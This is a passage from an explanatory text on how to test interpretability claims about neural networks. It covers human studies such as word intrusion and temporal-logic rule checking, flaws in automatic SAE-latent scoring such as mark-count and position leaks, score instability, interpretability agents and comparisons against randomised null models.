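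Intruder tests also rely on examples. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced one called word intrusion to test topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into themes. Participants saw a topic's five most probable words and one word from outside the topic, and had to find the word that didn't belong. Most people would quickly pick out "apple" from a list of animals. But in one topic about politics, 87.5% of participants chose "taxis", one of the topic's own words. Chang and colleagues also found that the models that best predicted new documents often had less coherent topics.

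The intruder task tests whether a group of examples belongs together. Because it uses no label, a bad label can't affect the result, but success doesn't show that a label is right. None of the five tasks shows that the rest of the model uses the unit, because showing that requires an intervention.

### Judging the rules of a game

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, such as "the robot always avoids its opponents and eventually reaches the flag". Engineers use it to specify what robots may do, and often call it interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made this claim. None had tested it on people other than its own authors. Three cited relevant social science research, but none used it in its method.

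Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal logic. Each participant judged 30 situations in a game of capture the flag on a grid. They saw the starting positions and a rule that restricted the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it.

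On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "guarantees a win" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards accepting the rules. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, although they needed to rule out every losing one. This mistake is dangerous in a safety check, which is meant to find the cases that go wrong.

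Confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal logic were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher accuracy (0.28).

Unfamiliar symbols probably don't explain the low scores. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees, and the format had no clear effect on accuracy. Rule length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no clear effect either, although a study of 62 people could miss a small one.

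The task was hard because one rule can permit many plans. Someone who failed it might still be able to predict what a small circuit would do for one patient. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students of a specification language called Z scored 89% on recognising symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. So people may read a formula correctly and still not see what follows from it. The 45% result is mainly evidence against the claim that people can check a system's safety by reading its rules.

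### What slows people down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity make a set of rules harder to use. Participants recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, using rules that linked an alien's situation or symptoms to what suited it. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to use the rules. Each question concerned a different alien, which discouraged participants from carrying over what they had learned from earlier questions.

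The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long on any answer. Every participant predicted recommendations, verified them, and judged whether changing the input would change whether a recommendation was right. The researchers varied the number of lines in the set of rules, the number of terms in each recommendation, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of intermediate concepts, which are conditions built from other conditions. For example, a set of rules might define "unsettled" as "rainy or grumpy" and then use "unsettled" in several lines.

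The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time taken to answer correctly. The two figures in each range come from the meal and medicine versions of the experiment.

| Change to the rules | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds slower |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds slower |
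| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds slower, not statistically clear |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | 7.9 to 13 seconds faster |

Intermediate concepts had statistically clear effects in both versions, but lines and terms had them in only one. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Questions about a change of input took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

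Naming a concept slowed people down, which is surprising because programmers name things to make code easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. If so, a gate network could be slower to use than a few long rules with the same logic, because every gate produces an intermediate result that the reader has to find and carry forward. However, the experiment didn't test circuits, and its verification questions never depended on the difference between OR and XOR, so they can't show how well people cope with XOR gates.

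### What 80% correct means

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image-recognition models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. The researchers collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

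When the examples were ordinary photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Larger and newer models did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images, which researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less helpful than photographs.

An accuracy of 80% sounds high, but guessing gives 50%. Suppose participants know the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guess in the rest. They get all of the first group right and half of the others, so

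accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

For an accuracy of 0.8, *k* is 0.6. On this simple model, people recognised the right image 60% of the time and guessed the other 40%. Participants often have a hunch, somewhere between knowing and guessing, so the 60% is a rough figure.

The score may also be too high, because people can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the images that fail to activate a unit all show corn, the new image without corn is the better choice, whatever the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still scored 60.0% for the models ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

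In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that ViT-B/32 is actually more interpretable. But subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline, which has more room to improve. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, so they are about equal. The control experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences between models on this task, but it only weakly supports ranking ViT-B/32 above ResNet-50.

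The choice of test images has a larger effect. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by using the images that gave the most extreme activity. When they repeated the experiment on two models with images from the 99th percentile of activity, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. Yet an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 12,800 of the dataset's roughly 1.28 million training images would activate it more.

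People could recognise a unit's most extreme images but were much worse at predicting its response to slightly less extreme ones. The units easiest to interpret in the original test didn't reliably remain easy in the harder one. A label based on a unit's strongest examples may be accurate for those examples but misleading for most of the model's inputs.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

Most of the units Zimmermann and colleagues tested were probably not the best candidates for interpretation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a latent, is inactive on most inputs. Researchers hope latents will be easier to interpret than neurons, and several recent studies have tested this with people.

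*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intruder task to 56 latents from a small language model. In each question, people saw four short texts that activated a latent and one that didn't, with the relevant words highlighted, and had to pick the one that didn't. Their accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It was over 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. On the texts that activated the latents most strongly, accuracy was 78%.

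The same correction for guessing lowers 65% to about 56%, which is close to the 60% for neurons in vision models, although the raw scores look far apart. The tasks, models and participants are too different for a direct comparison. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves. Two people's scores on 40 latents agreed well (correlation 0.87), but people who build sparse autoencoders may notice patterns that others would miss.

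Colin and colleagues gave participants no options to choose from, so they couldn't succeed by elimination. Participants studied images that activated a latent, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Clicking a place with average activity scored 50, and clicking the most active place scored 100. In the main analysis, which covered 377 participants and six models, median scores ranged from 71 to 86. An older type of model trained on labelled images scored highest, and all four newer, general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower. This supports Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that more capable models aren't automatically easier to interpret. A good score doesn't prove that people understood a latent, though, because someone who ignored the examples and clicked on the most prominent object might also beat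 50.

Naming a latent is also easier than predicting its activity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to describe two latents from a vision model and then predict how active each would be in different parts of new images. Most people recognised that one latent had to do with branches and the other with water, but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activity. Sixteen people and two latents are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a researcher who collected only the names would have missed this gap between naming and predicting.

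The newer studies give stronger evidence that people can interpret latents than that they can interpret whole models. People can find a pattern in many latents, including some that are only weakly active. They do worse when the activity is weak, and on some latents they do little better than guessing.

### Opinions about interpretability

It is easier to ask people how interpretable something is than to test whether they understand it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), online workers gave randomly chosen latents an average interpretability rating of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 32.6 for neurons. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters decided whether a latent had an explanation, focusing on its strongest examples. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that five raters found three kinds of sparse autoencoder about equally interpretable. Raters in the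 last two studies didn't know which kind of autoencoder they were judging, which protects against favouritism, but they may still have seen patterns that fail on new examples.

People's opinions may not match their accuracy. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer rules in English, but did no better with them. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident when describing latents from the model DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking task and different people's descriptions of its latents were the least consistent.

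Lage and colleagues found a closer match, since people generally preferred the explanations they could use faster. But the participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they answer faster, so they had a reason other than understanding to like quick questions. Ratings can show which explanations people will tolerate, but supporting a claim that people understand a model requires questions with right and wrong answers.

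### Participants, names and cost

The right participants depend on the claim, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation imply. Online workers can judge whether photographs share an obvious pattern, but a circuit meant for doctors needs to be tested with doctors. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) applied word intrusion in a specialised field, with ten philosophy students trained in the philosophy of science as participants. Screening also affects the results. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, so their accuracy figures describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

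Training may improve performance, but the kind of training matters. Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists who had learned Z, a formal specification language. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. A single session with beginners is therefore a harsh test of a tool that people would use every day, though it is a fair test of a claim that anyone can read the model.

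When specifications referred to things in the real world, the computer scientists in Vinter's research used everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. For example, someone who reads "smoker" in a medical rule may assume that it raises the risk, even if the rule lowers it. Lage and colleagues removed the effect of prior beliefs by using aliens, which is useful for studying logic, but a test of a real medical model also has to include the real names, because doctors need them to make sense of the rule.

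Cost limits how many units researchers can test. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Cost is one reason researchers often use language models instead of human participants.

Checking labels across a whole dataset costs even more. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies usually compare a label only with the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the label "animal" fits all of those images, and the comparison doesn't show that the neuron fails to respond to cats. Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked people whether a concept was present in images from across the dataset, and measured how well the answers correlated with the neuron's activity.

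Doing this for every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. Mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so if one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, a worker would wrongly report lizards in about 130 of every 1,000 images. The researchers reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720 by concentrating on the most informative images and combining several workers' answers according to how likely each was to be wrong. The saving depends partly on another model's guesses about which images contain the concept, but those guesses mainly determine which images people see.

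### A test for a code or a gate

Suppose a team claims that people can recognise what the codes in a language model stand for. The team could test the claim as follows.

1. Choose 40 codes at random from all those the model uses, including codes with no obvious meaning. Write a label for each from one set of texts, and keep other texts for the test.
2. For each code, collect ten passages in which it is active and ten in which it isn't. Draw the active ones at random from all its activations. Make half of the inactive ones near misses, such as a passage about candles in which the "fire" code is silent, and report the results for these separately.
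3. Show participants one passage at a time, with a label and one highlighted word, and ask whether the code is active on that word. With a single passage, they can't choose by elimination. Count mistakes on active and inactive passages separately to detect a bias towards "yes".
4. In half of the trials, replace the label with one from another of the 40 codes, without telling participants until afterwards.

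Shuffling the labels shows how much of the score depends on having the right label. Suppose people score 75% with the right labels and 70% with the wrong ones. The right labels then add little to the score, and people must be using some other clue. Perhaps the codes tend to activate on nouns, and participants tend to say "yes" to nouns. This control is as easy to run with people as with a language model. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a similar one on a language model, and its average score fell from 0.35 to about zero when they shuffled the descriptions of the images.

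If ten people judge each passage, five with each kind of label, the test needs 8,000 judgements. Two hundred participants could each judge one passage per code, so nobody would learn a code's behaviour during the test. At the $2.95 that Colin and colleagues paid for a session of 10 to 13 minutes, the test would cost $590, plus fees and replacements for people who fail the attention checks. Each code would get 100 judgements with each kind of label. For a single code, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points between the two kinds of label could be due to chance, and the margin is wider if some passages are much harder than others. The average over all 40 codes would be more precise.

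The team should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a machine judge for the intruder task and counts a latent as interpretable only if the judge's accuracy is at least 50%, where guessing would give 20%. If the test required only beating chance, even a nearly useless label would pass with enough trials.

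A gate needs a different test because its rule is already known, so the test should measure whether people can use that rule. Some participants could see (diabetic AND over sixty) OR smoker, predict the output for a patient, and say whether a given change would alter it. Others would see the same circuit with the names shuffled, as (smoker AND over sixty) OR diabetic, but have their answers scored against the real circuit.

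The best patients for this test are those for whom the two versions disagree. The real circuit flags a forty-year-old smoker without diabetes but not a forty-year-old diabetic who doesn't smoke, and the shuffled version does the reverse. People who follow the rule they are shown will be right with the real names and wrong with the shuffled ones. People who rely on what they already believe about smoking and diabetes will give the same answers in both conditions. The difference in accuracy shows how much participants used the rule.

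A third group could see invented names, such as symptoms of an alien. If this group follows the rule more accurately than the group with real names, prior beliefs are reducing accuracy. The team should include XOR gates and repeat the test with circuits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 gates, using the intended readers as participants. If accuracy drops sharply at ten gates, the team can still claim that people can use small circuits, but not that they can follow a network with thousands of gates.

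## Automatic scores

A team can test 40 codes with people, but a sparse autoencoder may have millions of latents, so researchers usually have one language model write an explanation of each unit and then have a language model test it. The resulting automatic interpretability score reflects how well a language model can predict the unit's activity from the explanation.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and then to predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Later researchers applied the method mainly to sparse autoencoder latents and added ways of scoring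 that need less compute.

### From passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical version.

1. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. They show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens highlighted. The explainer writes a short description of what the tokens have in common.
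3. They give this description to a language model, the scorer, along with other passages and no record of the latent's activity. The score measures how well the scorer's predictions match the truth.

In *simulation*, the original method, the scorer predicts how active the unit is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. Suppose the explanation is "fire" and the passage is "She lit a candle yesterday". The true activity on the five words is 0, 2, 0, 8, 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 6, 0, 6, 0. The correlation is 0.79 because the scorer picked the right words but predicted equal activity on both, while the unit is more active on "candle" than on "lit".

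In *detection*, the scorer judges only whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees a passage with certain tokens marked and judges whether they are the ones the explanation describes. If the explanation is "fire", the scorer should accept a mark on "candle" and reject one on "yesterday". An explanation that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is one reason Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

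Researchers often score these yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on silent ones. Suppose a test has 20 active passages and 5 silent ones. A scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. A scorer that gets 17 active and 4 silent passages right has a balanced accuracy of (85% + 80%)/2 = 82.5%.

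Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with the model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted various passages. The ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

### Passages that make the test too easy

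Explainers are often given only the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that the resulting explanations were specific and good at ruling out passages that don't activate the unit, but missed much of the unit's weaker activity. A test that also uses only the strongest examples doesn't reveal this fault.

Silent passages can also be too easy to classify. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, all about candles, and the label "fire" fits those 100 and another 100. The label correctly classifies every active passage and 9,800 of the 9,900 silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 99.5%, even though half the passages it fits don't activate the latent.

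Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures for this flaw in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took correct labels, either removed half of their matches at random or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures, including correlation, passed both tests. AUC, which equals balanced accuracy when every answer is yes or no, was among those that failed. Correlation became unreliable when the researchers computed it on a mix of the strongest examples and random ones, a common way to save money.

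One fix is to include near misses among the passages that don't activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by choosing passages that activate a similar latent instead.

An accurate label can also fit many units. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined human-written labels for 722 latents from two language models. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other latent. The repeated labels may be correct, since many latents in different layers may respond to plural nouns. But "the model uses its plural-noun latent" could refer to any of 101 latents, and a high detection score would not reveal the ambiguity. McCann proposes showing the scorer two passages, one that activates only the labelled latent and one that activates only a similar latent.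 If the label fits both latents equally well, the scorer will pick the right passage only about half the time.

### High scores without the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule that ignores the explanation could do on these tests. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores for latents. Chen drew 500 latents of GPT-2 Small at random and analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for them. The language models that scored these runs had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

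The answer leaks because the software marks active and silent passages differently. In an active passage, it marks the tokens on which the latent reaches at least 30% of its highest activity in that passage. A silent passage has no active tokens, so the software marks random ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% cut-off, so silent passages get more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

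Suppose every active passage has four active tokens, and two of them reach the cut-off. The active passages then get two marks each and the silent ones get four. Anyone who answers "no" when there are four marks and "yes" when there are two will get every passage right without knowing what the latent responds to.

Chen's rule had the advantage of receiving the number of marks on the silent passages. Another version worked out this number from the run itself, by answering "no" to the passages with the most marks. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On 27 runs for a larger model, Gemma, the difference between this version and the language models was too uncertain to tell which did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them and checked the reconstruction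 against the scoring software's own code.

A token's position also leaks information about where the latent is active. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are usually 17 tokens long, and the latent peaks on the middle token in 91.3% of the passages where it is active. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average simulation score of 0.732.

These rules show what a scorer could exploit, but the language models may not have exploited it. To test whether they were counting marks, Chen gave the silent passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used position. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, though those passages may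 have been harder.

Chen also built a cleaner simulation test for 49 latents, using ordinary web text cut at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average correlation between its predictions and the latents' actual activity was 0.331 with the true explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents. This is good evidence that the explanations carried information and that Jev used it, but the score is modest, since a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activity.

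Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages correlated at 0.732 with its ranking on the cleaner ones, and the test Chen had specified in advance found no harm to the ranking. But when Chen planted a position clue, the scores rose but the order of the latents changed little, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering. In the one published comparison of two sparse autoencoders that Chen could rescore, removing the clues from the marks changed the gap between the two autoencoders' scores by only 0.004 with Llama as the scorer, although Llama's scores hadn't reproduced the published order even with the clues left in.

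Bills and colleagues calculated correlations over pooled tokens from strongly activating passages and random ones, so a scorer gets credit for recognising the right passages even if it can't pick out the right tokens. For 400 of their neurons, GPT-4's average correlation was 0.160, while predicting the same activity on every token of the five strongest passages, and none elsewhere, would have scored 0.227. Chen therefore recommends reporting separately how well the predictions match the neuron's activity within passages.

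Codebooks would reduce the counting leak, because a selected code is fully active and no active token falls below the 30% cut-off. Rounding up could still help distinguish active passages from silent ones. If half the active passages have one active token and half have two, the average of 1.5 rounds up to two, so every silent passage gets two marks. Answering "yes" to one mark and "no" to two would then achieve a balanced accuracy of 75%.

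### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A scorer can also do well by using background knowledge of the subject. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied forward simulation with a language model, the simulator, in place of people. The simulator used explanations of a text classifier to predict the classifier's answers for new texts, rather than to predict one unit's activity.

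The classifier misclassified half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Perhaps the same texts mislead both the classifier and the simulators.

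Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly. One task was to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues caution that the simulators may still have made some use of the explanations.

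An earlier study had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". But explanations can then score highly by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, for example by linking Class_0 with "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it outscored every real method of the same type.

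Like people, a language model tested on the circuit (diabetic AND over sixty) OR smoker could rely on general medical knowledge, so it needs the same control with shuffled names.

### How the settings move the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change details that ought not to matter much. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the source of the text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the explanation and the explanation's wording.

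Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores due to stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps the same score across settings, and a value near 0 means a latent's score under one setting barely helps predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

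| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Most of this variation did not show up in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while the scores of individual latents rose and fell. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one random sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. If a team picks its "ten most interpretable latents" from a single sample, the selection may therefore be due to chance.

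Comparisons between types of sparse autoencoder are also less reliable. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Across all the scoring methods and both models, the settings together affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

Some of the instability may reflect real differences between datasets, since a latent for programming terms should score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. The intraclass correlation is also low when latents differ little, even if the measurement error is small. And the study used one scorer and one layer of each model. Still, fuzzing's low values are a concern because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Fuzzing scores may be informative when averaged over many latents, but a single latent's score deserves little trust.

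### Agents that design their own experiments

Newer systems let a language model choose which experiments to run. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to work out what each part does in six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

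The agent's analyses were competitive with the human ones but seldom matched them completely. The agent averaged 14.2 requests to its experimental tools for each part of a circuit, yet did only about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results all at once.

A match with the published answer may come from memory. One task used the widely studied sentences about Mary and John. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for this task without running any experiments, it listed the circuit's parts and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized them. For another task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

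To see how far the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions. The agent's performance fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so it must have used the evidence. With less shuffling, performance hardly fell, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still detectable.

The published answers can also be incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

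An alternative that needs no reference answers is to swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. By this measure, the groups in the published analyses were more coherent than random groups in all five tasks tested. This can support a claim that certain heads belong together, but it can't show that the name given to the group is right.

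### Which control repairs which fault

| Fault | Control |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits only a unit's strongest examples | Test it on new passages from the whole range of activity |
| The label is too broad | Use silent passages that nearly fit, including ones that activate similar units |
| Marks or positions give away the answer | Mark both kinds of passage in the same way, cut them at random points, and report the best rule that ignores the explanation |
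| The scorer already knows the subject | Compare with no explanation and with shuffled explanations |
| The explanation reveals hidden class names | Compare with an explanation that only names the class |
| The score depends on one sample | Repeat with several samples and report how well they agree |
| The agent remembers the published answer | Use unpublished circuits, or shuffle the experimental results |

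Another precaution is to use different models as explainer and scorer, which guards against a model favouring its own phrasing. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral each write descriptions and test the other's. However, two models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

Even with these controls, a low score can mean either that the latent has no coherent pattern or that the explainer missed one. To separate the two cases, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from three explainers and has people inspect selected latents. Another option is to score latents without an explanation, as Paulo and Belrose do with their intruder task. A language model's scores on this task had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, so a machine can probably identify which latents have a recognisable pattern before anyone tries to name it.

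### What a good score supports

With suitable controls, a good score supports the claim that the explanation predicts the unit's activity on passages like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the unit reflects anything the model learned, because units in untrained networks can score similarly (see "Comparisons with random models and known answers").

A high score also doesn't establish the unit's causal role. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally high in both cases, and researchers could tell them apart only by intervening on the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons by checking when the neurons were active and by intervening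 on them. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

Conversely, a latent with a poor score can still have a clear causal role. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model write words about reputation, although no simple description captured the inputs that activated it. They also scored explanations by whether a language model could recognise the effect of an intervention in the altered model's text. These scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so some latents that looked uninterpretable from their inputs were easier to explain by their effects.

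A good score also doesn't establish that people understand the unit. A language model can apply a long, heavily qualified description to hundreds of passages without losing track, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for length. In Paulo and Belrose's data, detection scores correlated with people's success at the intruder task at only 0.50. A team that wants to claim that people understand its units can use automatic scores to decide which ones to test, but it still has to test them with people.

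## Comparisons with random models and known answers

A high interpretability score is evidence that a model has learned something only if a model that has learned nothing would score lower. Researchers test this with a null model, a comparison system without the claimed learned structure, such as a network whose weights are still random. They can also run an interpretability method on a system whose contents they already know and check whether the method finds them.

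### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 places and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, they should expect about 500 false discoveries.

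*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. A team would choose a statistic, such as the average score of its labels, and compute it for the trained model and for *B* null models. The *p*-value is then

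*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, *p* is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none reaches the trained model's score, and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal states. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A probe on a random network can do well because the network still passes on a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" is often enough to tell whether the review is positive.

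In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input vectors for the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Most of the geographic information was therefore present before the layers processed the names, although the model would seem to have built a map of the world if the probes were compared only with guessing.

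### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

- One replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
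- One did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- One used the model's actual starting weights, from before training.

They also ran a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise at each occurrence, so the word "candle" had a different embedding each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every version, sampled 100 latents from each, and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain them and score the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored lower than the trained version in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

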